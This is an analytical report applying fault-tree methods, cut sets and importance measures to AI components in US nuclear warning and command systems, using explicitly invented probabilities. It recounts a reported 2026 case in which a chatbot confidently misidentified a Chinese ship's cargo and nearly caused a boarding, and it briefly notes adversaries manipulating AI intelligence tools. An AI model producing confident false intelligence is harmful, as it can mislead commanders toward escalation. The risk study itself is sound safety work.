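"The AI fails" is too vague for a basic event because AI failures can affect the tree in different ways. Some start the sequence, and the analyst gives these a rate, such as one every ten years. Others remove a barrier, which matters only once something else has started the sequence, so the analyst gives them a probability per alarm. In the formula for the 2013 tree, the first kind adds to a rate xᵢ, and the second raises a probability that multiplies the rate.

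| AI failure | Gate it feeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an attack that is not there | The OR gate for false alarms, or the AND gate that requires two sensors to agree | Starts the sequence |
| Fails to recognise a harmless cause | An AND gate, together with the harmless cause | Removes a barrier |
| States false intelligence with confidence | An OR gate for the causes of a crisis, or the voting gate that includes strategic warning | Starts a crisis, or makes a false alarm more convincing |
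| Goes silent | In calm times, an AND gate together with an alarm that staff need to explain; in a crisis, the OR gate for false alarms | Removes a barrier in calm times and may start the sequence in a crisis |
| Produces a wrong output, or none, because an adversary manipulated it | An OR gate beneath each of the failures above | Depends on which failure it causes |

For a false report of an attack, the place of the AI's error in the fault tree depends on which data the AI receives. If it reads only satellite data, the radars can still contradict it, so its error is one input to the AND gate that requires both satellites and radars to report an attack. If it fuses satellite and radar data into a single assessment, its error enters above that gate, as the faulty chip's did in 1980. The system DIU requested would have this weakness, although DIU also asks for confidence scores and a record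 of where the data came from, which could help an operator notice that only one sensor supports an assessment.

A warning system can fail to recognise a harmless cause only when there is a real object or signal, such as the Norwegian rocket of 1995 or the sunlight that misled Soviet satellites in 1983. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context to judge whether one is a threat. Petrov drew on that kind of context when he reasoned about the five missiles.

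Failing to explain a harmless event can cause as many false alarms as reporting a non-existent attack, but it requires a different remedy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system reports a non-existent attack once every ten years. Two puzzling but harmless events also occur each year, and the system fails to explain one in twenty of them. Each failure then adds 0.1 false alarms a year. Advance notice of research rocket launches would reduce only the false alarms from unexplained events.

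False intelligence can affect the fault tree even if no sensor gives a false reading. An AI summary might wrongly indicate that an adversary is preparing to attack, which would make strategic warning positive. According to Blair's account of NORAD, a false alarm from a single sensor would then be enough for high confidence. The same kind of error in a decision-support tool could strengthen the case for launching, especially if advisers show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. This would remove a barrier by raising the probability that the leader orders a launch.

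If an AI system stops producing output in calm times, staff have to explain an alarm without it and may run out of time. In a crisis, the loss of output could itself cause alarm, much as the unexplained loss of a sensor would have at NORAD. Nobody knows whether commanders would react to a failed AI system the same way, but they would have more reason to if it were their only view of the sensor data.

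Silence could also hide a real attack, a serious failure that lies outside this tree. Under the "always/never" rule in US nuclear policy, as Hays explains it, the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. A tree for unintended launch covers only ways of using the weapons when nobody should. An AI system tuned to dismiss more warnings would therefore look like an improvement in this tree even if it missed more real attacks.

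Manipulation is best treated as a cause of the other four failures, because listing it beside them would count the same error twice. Shanahan expects adversaries to fabricate audio or video of leaders and to use language models for disinformation that distorts the indicators behind strategic warning. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports a similar concern from STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, who argues that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions. An adversary trying only to hide its own forces could set off a false alarm by mistake. Adversaries would also be most likely to attempt manipulation during a crisis, so an analyst should not treat the two as independent.

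AI that routes communications would mostly handle genuine orders. If it lost or delayed one, the failure would again lie outside the tree. But if it also validated orders, accepting a false one would remove a barrier in the accidental or unauthorised branch. A maintenance system that overlooked a worn part would affect the tree one level lower, by raising the failure probability of a sensor or safety device already in it.

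### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed one such failure in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified what was on board. The analyst then used AI to help write up this conclusion in the military's usual report format, and the military responded by preparing to intercept the ship.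 Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

CNN's account relies on four unnamed people. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment. One of the four said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN itself wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked" escalating into armed conflict, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

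Accounts also differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command, but the CNN passage credits officials who examined the analyst's report. CNN's version is more reassuring because in it someone other than the analyst checked the report.

No sensor reported a missile, so the incident does not belong with the tree's false alarms. It belongs under the crisis condition:

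```
US-Chinese crisis under way
└─ OR
   ├─ Crisis from other causes
   └─ Crisis from a false AI-written report
      └─ AND
         ├─ Report misidentifies a ship's cargo         (happened)
         ├─ Nobody finds the error before the boarding  (did not happen)
         └─ The boarding grows into a crisis            (untested)
```

Even if all three inputs had occurred, a mistaken launch would still have required a false alarm, its promotion and a leader's order. But a crisis makes each of these more dangerous. The 2013 tree's estimate, that the risk in a crisis is several hundred times that of a calm day, applies to the United States and Russia. The figure might be quite different for China.

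The effect would be easier to estimate if the ship were Russian. Suppose, using an invented figure, that incidents like this one raised the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis by half. The crisis branch would also grow by half. That branch accounts for about half of the mean risk in the 2013 tree, so the total would rise by about a quarter without any change to the missile-warning system.

The first two inputs in the diagram are not independent. The chatbot supplied the error, and AI formatting then made it harder to spot by making the report look like any other intelligence product. An analyst who multiplied the inputs' individual probabilities would underestimate the risk.

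The promises of human control would not have helped, because nobody was considering a nuclear launch, the chatbot was not part of NC3, and humans decided both to prepare the operation and to stop it. A year before CNN's report, Shanahan had warned that language models used outside NC3 could influence assessments that later shape nuclear decisions. He proposed that leaders require any assessment supporting nuclear planning to explicitly disclose its use of generative AI. A similar rule for all intelligence reports might have prompted an earlier check on the ship's cargo, since officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they investigated. A week before CNN published its story, Shanahan (2026) argued in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that the most consequential risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe, without any direct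 authority over the weapons.

The opportunities for such errors are growing. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level. CNN found that different parts of the military and intelligence community use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The rate of this basic event depends on how many reports people write with AI and how reliable each one is. If one report in a million caused a dangerous operation (again an invented figure), a million reports a year would cause one such operation a year on average.

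## Minimal cut sets of a launch tree with an AI component

The false report about the Chinese ship could have led to a nuclear launch only in combination with other failures, and minimal cut sets show which ones. A cut set is any group of basic events that would cause the top event if they all occurred, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary.

### A worked example with invented numbers

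The example builds on the two-out-of-three rule that Blair, in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, attributed to NORAD, with satellites, radars and strategic intelligence as the three sources. Now suppose that analysts use AI to help produce the intelligence:

```
Mistaken launch in one crisis                       (top event)
└─ AND
   ├─ High-confidence assessment of an attack
   │  └─ VOTE: at least 2 of 3
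   │     ├─ S: false satellite indication           0.01
   │     ├─ R: false radar indication               0.001
   │     └─ A: AI-assisted intelligence falsely
   │           reports an imminent attack           0.1
   ├─ H: staff do not resolve the alarm in time     0.2
   └─ L: the leader orders a launch                 0.1
```

All five probabilities are invented. Each applies to a single crisis, and those for H and L are conditional on an alarm reaching that stage. The example assumes that the five events are independent and that false indications in the same crisis overlap in time.

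Blair based his book on discussions with American and Russian experts, and NORAD may have changed the rule since. Peter Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) examines a partly redacted STRATCOM document from 2011. The document rates warning coverage by whether infrared sensors and radars can both detect a launch, and it defines strategic warning separately, as a notice that probably comes from intelligence. If only satellites and radars counted towards high confidence, a false AI report could not replace a sensor detection, and A would drop out of the example. Barrett and colleagues describe a still stricter test for calm times, in which high confidence requires confirmation from more than one radar system.

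### Finding the sets

To find the minimal cut sets, an analyst writes the tree as a logical expression, with a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR. The vote passes if any two of the sources are wrong, or if all three are:

Launch = (S·R + S·A + R·A + S·R·A)·H·L

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives four cut sets:

Launch = S·R·H·L + S·A·H·L + R·A·H·L + S·R·A·H·L

The five-event set at the end contains S·R·H·L, which is enough to cause a launch without A. The analyst therefore deletes the longer set, a step Andrews and Lunt call absorption. This leaves three minimal cut sets: S·R·H·L, S·A·H·L and R·A·H·L.

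Two other rules simplify larger expressions. An event that appears twice in one set counts once, and the analyst drops any set that repeats another. Andrews and Lunt note that two engineers will probably draw different trees for the same system, but the trees will have the same minimal cut sets if their logic is the same.

The rule about repeated events matters if one AI model does several jobs. Suppose a single failure, M, caused both the false satellite indication and the false intelligence. S·A·H·L would become M·M·H·L, which reduces to M·H·L, so one failure would satisfy a vote meant to require two. An analyst who gave the failure a different name in each place would miss this. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that inconsistent names can make a single failure look like a double one.

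### Adding up the probabilities

Multiplying the inputs gives the probability of each set.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation (invented inputs) | Probability per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| S-A-H-L | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.00002 |
| R-A-H-L | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |
| S-R-H-L | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.0000002 |
| Sum | | 0.0000222 |

The exact probability of a launch is slightly lower, at 0.00002216, or about one in 45,000 such crises. All three sets are complete when all five events occur, so the sum counts those cases three times instead of once. They have a probability of 0.00000002, so subtracting the two extra counts removes 0.00000004 and gives the exact figure.

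The simple sum is called the rare-event approximation. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), it is generally within 10% of the true value if the total is below 0.1, and any error is on the high side. Here the error is about 0.2%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any realistic inputs. The approximation becomes inaccurate when the events are common. If S, R and A each had a probability of 0.5, adding the probabilities of the three pairs would give a 75% chance of a high-confidence assessment, but the true chance would be 50%.

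Correcting for every overlap is impractical in a large tree. Andrews and Lunt calculate that a tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets has about five billion pairs to correct for, then about 170 trillion groups of three, and so on. Some real trees have more than a million sets. Software therefore often ignores any set whose probability is below a cutoff, such as one in a trillion.

Binary decision diagrams give the exact answer without these corrections. A diagram of this kind is a series of yes-or-no questions about the basic events, arranged so that no two routes through it can both happen. Their probabilities can then simply be added. Contini and Matuzas (2010), in *Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, give the formula for each question:

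Q = q × Q₁ + (1 − q) × Q₀

Here q is the probability that the event occurs, Q₁ is the probability of the outcome if it does, and Q₀ is the probability of the outcome if it does not.

In the example, the analyst could first consider whether A, the false AI report, occurs. If it does, the vote needs only S or R, and the probability that at least one occurs is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. If it does not, the vote needs both S and R, and the probability that both occur is 0.00001. The probability of a high-confidence assessment is therefore 0.1 × 0.01099 + 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.001108. Multiplying by 0.2 for H and 0.1 for L again gives 0.00002216.

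Xing, in *Maintenance-Oriented Fault Tree Analysis of Component Importance*, calls this diagram the most efficient way to solve a tree in which the order of failures does not matter. NASA recommends using it alongside minimal cut sets, because the sets show which combinations of failures to worry about and the diagram gives an exact total.

### Where AI appears in the list

In this example, a false AI report leads to a launch only if a sensor also gives a false indication, staff fail to resolve the alarm, and the leader orders a launch. Vesely and colleagues recommend designing systems with AND gates as close as possible to the top of the tree, so that no single failure is enough. Here, such a gate requires both H and L. Because they are in every cut set, halving the probability of either would halve the total.

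AI is nevertheless in the two most likely sets, and S-A-H-L alone makes up about nine-tenths of the total. The 0.1 for A is invented, but AI would be in both of the top sets at any probability above 0.01 per crisis. S-A-H-L is more likely than S-R-H-L as long as a false AI report is more likely than a false radar indication, which has a probability of 0.001. R-A-H-L is more likely than S-R-H-L as long as a false AI report is more likely than a false satellite indication, which has a probability of 0.01.

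The assumption that false indications overlap in time probably makes S-R-H-L look too likely compared with the AI sets. Two sensor alarms at random times in a three-week crisis would occur within 27 minutes of each other, Marsh's window for land-based missiles, in only about one case in 560. Intelligence can remain relevant for much longer. According to the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses, strategic warning may come "minutes, hours, days, or longer" before hostilities. A false report that went uncorrected for one week would cover a third of the crisis, so a sensor alarm could easily coincide with it.

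If a crisis has already made strategic warning positive, the AI error would make no difference, because commanders would already expect an attack. An analyst would replace A with a house event set to true. The minimal cut sets would become S-H-L and R-H-L, and the total would rise about tenfold, to 0.00022. A false AI report is therefore most dangerous when tension is high enough for commanders to believe it but not high enough to convince them of an attack by itself.

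A launch tree for Russia would need different minimal cut sets. Barrett and colleagues cite an account of Russian procedures in which a missile-attack signal can be based on radar data alone, although the criteria might then be stricter. If radar data alone were enough for high confidence, R-H-L would be a minimal cut set, and absorption would delete S-R-H-L and R-A-H-L.

### Letting AI raise the alarm alone, or removing people

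Suppose that a false AI report was enough to raise the alarm without a second source. This could happen if one AI system fused satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment and commanders saw nothing else. The expression would become:

Launch = (A + S·R + S·A + R·A)·H·L

A absorbs both S·A and R·A, leaving A-H-L and S-R-H-L. The probability of A-H-L is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one launch in 500 crises. The AI and the sensors are no less reliable than before, but the risk is about 90 times as high because the AI's error no longer has to coincide with a sensor's.

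Removing a human safeguard also shortens the sets. H is the event that staff *fail* to resolve an alarm, so if nobody checks, H is certain and drops out of every set. The same is true of L if launch no longer requires a leader's order.

| Change to the example | Minimal cut sets | Launch probability per crisis (invented inputs) | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S-A-H-L, R-A-H-L, S-R-H-L | 0.000022 | 1 |
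| No staff check | S-A-L, R-A-L, S-R-L | 0.00011 | 5 |
| No leader's decision | S-A-H, R-A-H, S-R-H | 0.00022 | 10 |
| Neither human step | S-A, R-A, S-R | 0.0011 | 50 |
| AI alone can raise the alarm | A-H-L, S-R-H-L | 0.0020 | 90 |
| AI alone can raise the alarm, and neither human step | A, S-R | 0.10 | 4,500 |

Only the last row contains a set with a single event. In that row, an AI error is enough to cause a launch, so the total is essentially the AI's error rate. A promise to keep a human in charge of the launch order rules out that row but allows the row above, where AI alone raises the alarm and both human steps remain.

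A human step can also disappear without anyone deciding to automate it. An apparent attack by submarine-launched missiles could leave so little time to decide that H would be close to 1, even with staff at their posts.

Procedures can change in a crisis too. The 2011 instruction covers a separate system that warns regional forces of shorter-range missiles. In peacetime, its operators must take two actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This is consistent with the system's design, which accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. However, Hayes points out that the regional system shares satellites and ground stations with the strategic warning system, and he worries that regional errors could spread to it.

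### Launches that need no false warning

One AND gate is enough to sketch the other branch of the tree, accidental or unauthorised launch:

```
Launch by accident or on a false warning            (top event)
└─ OR
   ├─ Mistaken launch                 (the example above)
   └─ Accidental or unauthorised launch
      └─ AND
         ├─ X: a fault or a person starts a launch
         │     without a valid order
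         └─ Y: the safeguards fail to stop it
```

This adds one minimal cut set, X-Y, to the three in the original example. This cut set shares no events with them, so better sensors or more careful intelligence would not make it less likely. If an AI system validated launch orders, its acceptance of a false order would belong under Y.

The sketch assigns no probabilities, not even invented ones. In a passage posted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), Blair wrote that the United States and Russia have very strict safeguards but that the real level of protection against unauthorised launch "defies precise estimation".

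Accidents that could set off a warhead without launching it fall outside this branch. Podvig puts them in a separate category and thinks most would probably not have led to nuclear escalation.

### Why short sets are not always the likeliest

X-Y has only two events, while each set in the original example has four, but this does not show that X-Y is more likely. NASA's rule of thumb is that the smallest sets should generally have the highest probabilities, and this often works for ordinary hardware. In a pressure tank that Vesely and colleagues analyse, the failure of one relay is enough to rupture the tank and has a probability of 0.00003. The most likely pair of failures has a probability of 0.00000001, which is 3,000 times lower. Every part in that system has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, so adding another part to a set makes the set at least 10,000 times less likely.

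The launch example contains events that are much more likely. Adding H to a set divides its probability by only five, and adding A or L divides it by ten. The three original sets each have four events, but the most likely set is 100 times as probable as the least likely.

NASA advises analysts to check a finished tree against failures that have already happened, and the launch example fails this check. When someone fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computers, the false attack did not come from a satellite, a radar or an intelligence report. The tree therefore needs another basic event, C, for false data in the command centre's computers. C bypasses the vote and creates a new minimal cut set, C-H-L, which may be less likely than some longer set.

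If C had an invented probability of 0.00001 per crisis, C-H-L would have a probability of 0.0000002. That is one-hundredth of the figure for S-A-H-L, even though C-H-L has one fewer event. The real figure for H might also be below 0.2 in such a case, because raw sensor data can expose the error. Forden and colleagues report that US leaders recognized the simulated attack as false by looking at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.

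Missing events like C are one reason to distrust very small totals. NASA regards probabilities of about one in a billion or lower as fictitious, and as a sign that the analyst has overlooked more likely routes to the top event. Long sets are especially suspect because multiplying many probabilities produces a tiny number, and the events may not be independent. In one example from Vesely and colleagues, a four-event set includes the failures of three identical timers. If one cause could disable all three, the set would in effect contain only two events.

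## Birnbaum, Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth for the AI component

The most likely minimal cut set in the worked example includes a false AI report, but a list of cut sets does not quantify how much that report matters. Importance measures do this for each basic event. The AI is the most important of the three warning sources by some measures and the least important by others.

Most importance measures compare the same three probabilities. Q is the probability of the top event, which in the example is 0.00002216 per crisis. Q₁ is the top event's probability if a given basic event is certain to occur, and Q₀ is its probability if that basic event cannot occur. The example's inputs are invented, so every value below is too.

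| Basic event | Its probability, q | Q₁ | Q₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false AI-assisted intelligence | 0.1 | 0.0002198 | 0.0000002 |
| S: false satellite indication | 0.01 | 0.002018 | 0.000002 |
| R: false radar indication | 0.001 | 0.00218 | 0.00002 |
| H: staff do not resolve the alarm | 0.2 | 0.0001108 | 0 |
| L: leader orders a launch | 0.1 | 0.0002216 | 0 |

### Birnbaum importance

The statistician Z. William Birnbaum proposed his measure in 1969. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define it as the rate at which the top event's probability changes when one basic event's probability changes and all the others stay the same:

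Birnbaum importance = ∂Q/∂q = Q₁ − Q₀

The two forms are equal because Q = q × Q₁ + (1 − q) × Q₀ is linear in q, with a slope of Q₁ − Q₀. For the AI, this slope is 0.0002198 − 0.0000002, or about 0.00022. It is 0.0020 for the satellites and 0.0022 for the radars.

Multiplying the slope by a change in q gives the change in risk. If better software reduced A from 0.10 to 0.09, the launch probability would fall by 0.01 × 0.00022 = 0.0000022, which is about a tenth of the total.

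Rausand shows in *Component Importance* that Birnbaum importance also equals the probability that a component is critical, meaning that, given the state of everything else, this one component decides the outcome. The AI is critical when exactly one sensor gives a false indication, staff would not resolve the alarm and the leader would order a launch. This is true in about one crisis in 4,550. The satellites are critical in about one crisis in 500, because only one of the other two sources has to be wrong, and the AI is wrong in a tenth of crises. The AI's unreliability therefore raises the sensors' Birnbaum importance but not its own. If A fell to 0.01, the satellites' Birnbaum importance would drop to about a ninth of its current value, and the AI's would stay at 0.00022.

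Haugen and Rausand suggest that this independence from the event's own probability may be a weakness. They also describe how an analyst can start with rough estimates, calculate Birnbaum importance, and then look for better data on the events that score highest. In the example, this would mean studying the radars before the AI, which makes sense only if the two error rates are about equally uncertain.

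### Fussell-Vesely importance

J. B. Fussell published this measure in 1975. It also carries the name of William Vesely, who later co-wrote the *Fault Tree Handbook*. It is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. A good approximation for rare events is:

Fussell-Vesely importance ≈ (sum of the probabilities of the cut sets containing the event) ÷ (sum for all cut sets)

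The AI is in two of the three cut sets, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is (0.00002 + 0.000002) ÷ 0.0000222 = 0.99. The value is 0.91 for the satellites and 0.10 for the radars. H and L each have a value of 1 because they are in every set.

Unlike Birnbaum importance, Fussell-Vesely importance depends on how often the event occurs as well as on its place in the tree. However, it changes very little once it is close to 1. Halving the AI's error rate to 0.05 would roughly halve the probability of a launch, but the AI's Fussell-Vesely importance would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, because almost every remaining launch would still involve a false AI report.

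### Risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined the next two measures in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They wanted to separate a safety feature's importance in keeping risk at its present level from its importance in reducing risk further.

Risk achievement worth = Q₁ ÷ Q

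Risk reduction worth = Q ÷ Q₀

The AI's risk achievement worth is 0.0002198 ÷ 0.00002216 = 9.9, so a launch would be about ten times as likely if the AI report were certain to be false. An adversary who took control of the intelligence software might cause this. The risk achievement worth is 91 for the satellites and 98 for the radars. It is 5 for H and 10 for L, so a launch would be five times as likely without the staff check and ten times as likely without the leader's decision.

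An event that happens often cannot have a high risk achievement worth. Q is at least q × Q₁, so the ratio Q₁ ÷ Q cannot exceed 1 ÷ q. The AI's risk achievement worth is 9.9, just below its limit of 10, while the radars' limit is 1,000.

Failure here means a false alarm, so removing a warning source has the opposite effect on the basic event from removing a safety pump in a power plant. If a plant takes the pump out of service, the basic event "pump unavailable" becomes certain, and risk achievement worth gives the effect. Switching off a warning source stops it from raising false alarms, so the basic event becomes impossible and risk reduction worth is the relevant measure.

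For the AI, risk reduction worth is 0.00002216 ÷ 0.0000002 = 111. If its reports could never be false, the risk would be 111 times smaller, because a launch would require both sensors to be wrong. The value is 11 for the satellites and 1.1 for the radars. H and L have no finite value, since the risk would be zero if staff always resolved the alarm or the leader never ordered a launch. These figures cover only false alarms, not any harm from missing a real attack, and the AI's value holds only if nothing equally fallible replaces it.

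### Criticality importance and the conversions

Criticality importance corrects Birnbaum's measure for how often the event occurs. It is the probability that a component was critical and had failed, given that the whole system has failed:

Criticality importance = Birnbaum importance × q ÷ Q

The AI's criticality importance is 0.0002196 × 0.1 ÷ 0.00002216 = 0.99, which is very close to its Fussell-Vesely importance. Rausand notes that the two measures usually give similar results. They differ when an event is part of a completed cut set but the top event would have occurred without it. If all three warning sources are wrong, for example, Fussell-Vesely importance includes the case because a cut set containing the AI is complete. Criticality importance excludes it because the two sensors would have been enough without the AI.

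An analyst who knows Q, q and the Birnbaum importance can calculate the other measures based on Q₁ and Q₀:

Risk achievement worth = 1 + Birnbaum importance × (1 − q) ÷ Q

Risk reduction worth = 1 ÷ (1 − criticality importance)

Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give the second conversion with Fussell-Vesely importance in place of criticality. This substitution works well for small values but poorly for values near 1. For the AI, the formula gives 100 with the rounded value of 0.99 and 123 with the unrounded 0.992, instead of 111.

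| Basic event | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI | 0.00022 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 111 | 0.99 |
| S: satellites | 0.0020 | 0.91 | 91 | 11 | 0.91 |
| R: radars | 0.0022 | 0.10 | 98 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| H: staff | 0.00011 | 1 | 5 | No finite value | 1 |
| L: leader | 0.00022 | 1 | 10 | No finite value | 1 |

Definitions vary, so published values need checking before they are compared with these. Rausand mentions a version of risk achievement worth that subtracts 1 from the ratio, which would change the AI's value from 9.9 to 8.9. Karanta, in *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, defines risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth as ratios, but his results table lists differences between probabilities under the same names.

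### Why the AI ranks both first and last

Among the three warning sources, the AI ranks first by Fussell-Vesely importance and last by Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth. Most of the present risk comes from combinations of failures that include an AI error. Because the AI is already wrong so often, making it wrong every time would add comparatively little risk. The radars are almost never wrong, so they contribute little to the present risk, but a radar network that constantly reported missiles would make a launch 98 times as likely. It would supply one of the two votes needed from the three sources, and the error-prone AI could easily supply the other.

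The reversal does not depend on the particular numbers. In a two-out-of-three vote with independent errors, the source that is wrong most often always ranks first by Fussell-Vesely importance and last by risk achievement worth. It also ranks last by Birnbaum importance as long as each source is wrong less than half the time. Comparing the AI with the satellites shows why:

Birnbaum importance of S − Birnbaum importance of A = (A − S) × (1 − 2R) × H × L

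This is positive whenever A is larger than S and R is below 0.5. If the AI became the most reliable source, the rankings would reverse again, and it would rank last by Fussell-Vesely importance and first by Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth.

*Importance Measures*, a set of engineering lecture slides by Naseri, shows the same pattern in a two-out-of-three system whose components fail with probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The least reliable component has the highest Fussell-Vesely importance, at 0.84, and the lowest risk achievement worth, at 13.75. The most reliable component has values of 0.47 and 22.67. Karanta's example, which also uses invented probabilities, is a control system that fails to shut down a spacecraft's overheating reactor. Hot fuel ranks first by Fussell-Vesely importance because the failure cannot happen without it, but the temperature sensor ranks first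 by Birnbaum importance.

The rankings disagree because the measures suit different decisions. Someone choosing what to improve needs Fussell-Vesely importance, criticality importance or risk reduction worth. Halving the AI's error rate would cut the launch probability by about 50%, compared with 45% for the satellites and 5% for the radars. Halving H or L would cut it very slightly more than halving A. None of the measures includes cost, so a cheap improvement to the satellites could still be better value than an expensive one to the AI.

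Risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding what to protect from getting worse. Naseri recommends it for maintenance and surveillance decisions. In the example, it would support strict checks on radar software updates, even though the radars contribute little to the risk now. He adds that it suits temporary changes better than permanent ones, because a component that has permanently deteriorated is seldom useless all the time. For example, if an AI model slowly became less accurate as the world changed and A rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the risk would roughly double. The tenfold increase that risk achievement worth measures would greatly overstate the damage.

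Birnbaum importance helps when the size of a possible change is already known. Suppose engineers could subtract 0.001 from any one of the three error probabilities. For the radars, this would eliminate false indications and cut the launch probability by about 10%. The same reduction would lower the AI's error probability from 0.1 to 0.099 and cut the launch probability by only 1%. The AI therefore looks like the better target when engineers can reduce each error rate by the same percentage, but not when they can reduce each by the same absolute amount.

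Criticality importance is useful for deciding what to check first after a failure, which is why Naseri connects it with repair checklists. For a launch tree, staff would need the checklist before the top event, while they could still prevent it. If NORAD had reached high confidence in an attack that was not happening, the AI report would be wrong in 99% of cases and the radar indication in 10%. Staff trying to explain the alarm should therefore question the AI report first. They would not yet know whether the attack was real, but if it was not, they would be most likely to find an error there.

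### Does AI cause 99% of the risk?

The Fussell-Vesely importances are 0.99 for the AI, 0.91 for the satellites, 0.10 for the radars, and 1 each for the staff and the leader. Because these values add up to 4, they cannot be shares of the total risk, and the AI's 0.99 does not mean that AI causes 99% of the risk and everything else causes 1%.

They add up to 4 because every minimal cut set has four members. Imagine 1,000 mistaken launches, each in a separate crisis like the one in the example. About 901 would involve a false satellite indication and a false AI report, 90 a false radar indication and a false AI report, and nine false indications from both sensors. (In about one of the 1,000, all three sources would be wrong.) The same launch counts towards the score of every event in its cut set:

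| Basic event | Launches out of 1,000 that involve it |
|---|---|
| A: AI | 991 |
| S: satellites | 910 |
| R: radars | 99 |
| H: staff | 1,000 |
| L: leader | 1,000 |
| Total | 4,000 |

Karanta's reactor example has the same property. Each combination of failures in it has two members, and its four Fussell-Vesely values add up to about 2.

The AI's 0.99 means that a false AI report would be present in 99% of launches. Nearly all of those launches would not have happened without the false report, but none would have happened if staff had resolved the alarm or if the leader had declined to launch. When several things are each necessary for an outcome, probability theory offers no unique way to divide responsibility among them.

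The 0.99 means that a false AI report is present in almost every launch. It is also easy to confuse with the chance that a false AI report leads to a launch, which is Q₁, or about one in 4,550.

The contributions of cut sets come much closer to being true shares of the risk because cut sets hardly overlap, so it is fair to say that 99% of the risk comes from combinations of failures that include the AI.

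There is also a measure for individual events whose values add up to exactly 1. Karanta and Naseri both describe the differential importance measure, which is the fraction of a small total change in risk that comes from a change in one input:

Differential importance = (Birnbaum importance × change in q) ÷ (the same product summed over all events)

The AI's share of the risk depends on how the analyst assumes the five probabilities change. If all five change by the same percentage, the AI's share is 25%, the satellites' is 23%, the radars' is 2%, and the staff and the leader have 25% each. If all five change by the same absolute amount, the AI's share is only 5%, while the satellites have 43% and the radars 46%. Both sets of shares are arithmetically correct, so anyone who quotes "AI's share of the risk" should state the assumption behind it.

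### Several AI components at once

The example has one AI component, but a military that trusted AI with intelligence reports might also use it to interpret satellite data. S and A would then both be AI errors. Adding their Fussell-Vesely values counts S-A-H-L twice and gives 0.91 + 0.99 = 1.90, but a fraction of the total can't exceed 1.

The joint value is 1.00 because every minimal cut set contains S, A or both. Two of the three sources must be wrong for the vote to pass, so no launch could happen without at least one AI error. The voting rule gives any two of the three sources a joint value of 1.00, including the satellites and radars.

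Risk achievement worth does not add up either. The separate values for S and A are 91 and 9.9, but if both errors were certain, the vote would always pass and a launch would be about 900 times as likely as now. Naseri explains how to calculate this without a common mistake. The analyst replaces every member of the group with a single event, here called G, and simplifies the expression before setting G to true:

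(S·R + S·A + R·A)·H·L becomes (G·R + G·G + R·G)·H·L, which reduces to G·H·L

Setting S and A to 1 without simplifying would make the bracketed sum 1 + 2R, or 1.002, which cannot be a probability.

These calculations treat the two AI errors as independent. If the errors had a common cause, the group's risk achievement worth would matter more, because both could occur together much more often than if they were independent.

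Joint importance can also be much *larger* than any individual value suggests. Suppose 50 AI tools could each put a false report into the intelligence system, and each had a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.004. If no cut set contained two of them, their joint importance would be 0.20. An analyst who looked at the tools one by one might dismiss all 50, although a fifth of the risk involved them. This is a realistic concern for the US military, where different commands use different AI tools.

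Cheok, Parry and Sherry concluded in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (1998) that the importance of a group of components has no simple relationship to the importance of each component in it. An analyst has to calculate the group's value directly from the fault tree.

### How nuclear regulators use the measures

These measures have the most practical influence in civil nuclear power. NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) lets the owner of a US power reactor sort its equipment by importance to safety and apply less demanding requirements to the least important parts. NRC guidance describes four classes, based on whether a component has the older label "safety-related" and whether it is significant for safety, a newer judgement that relies partly on importance measures.

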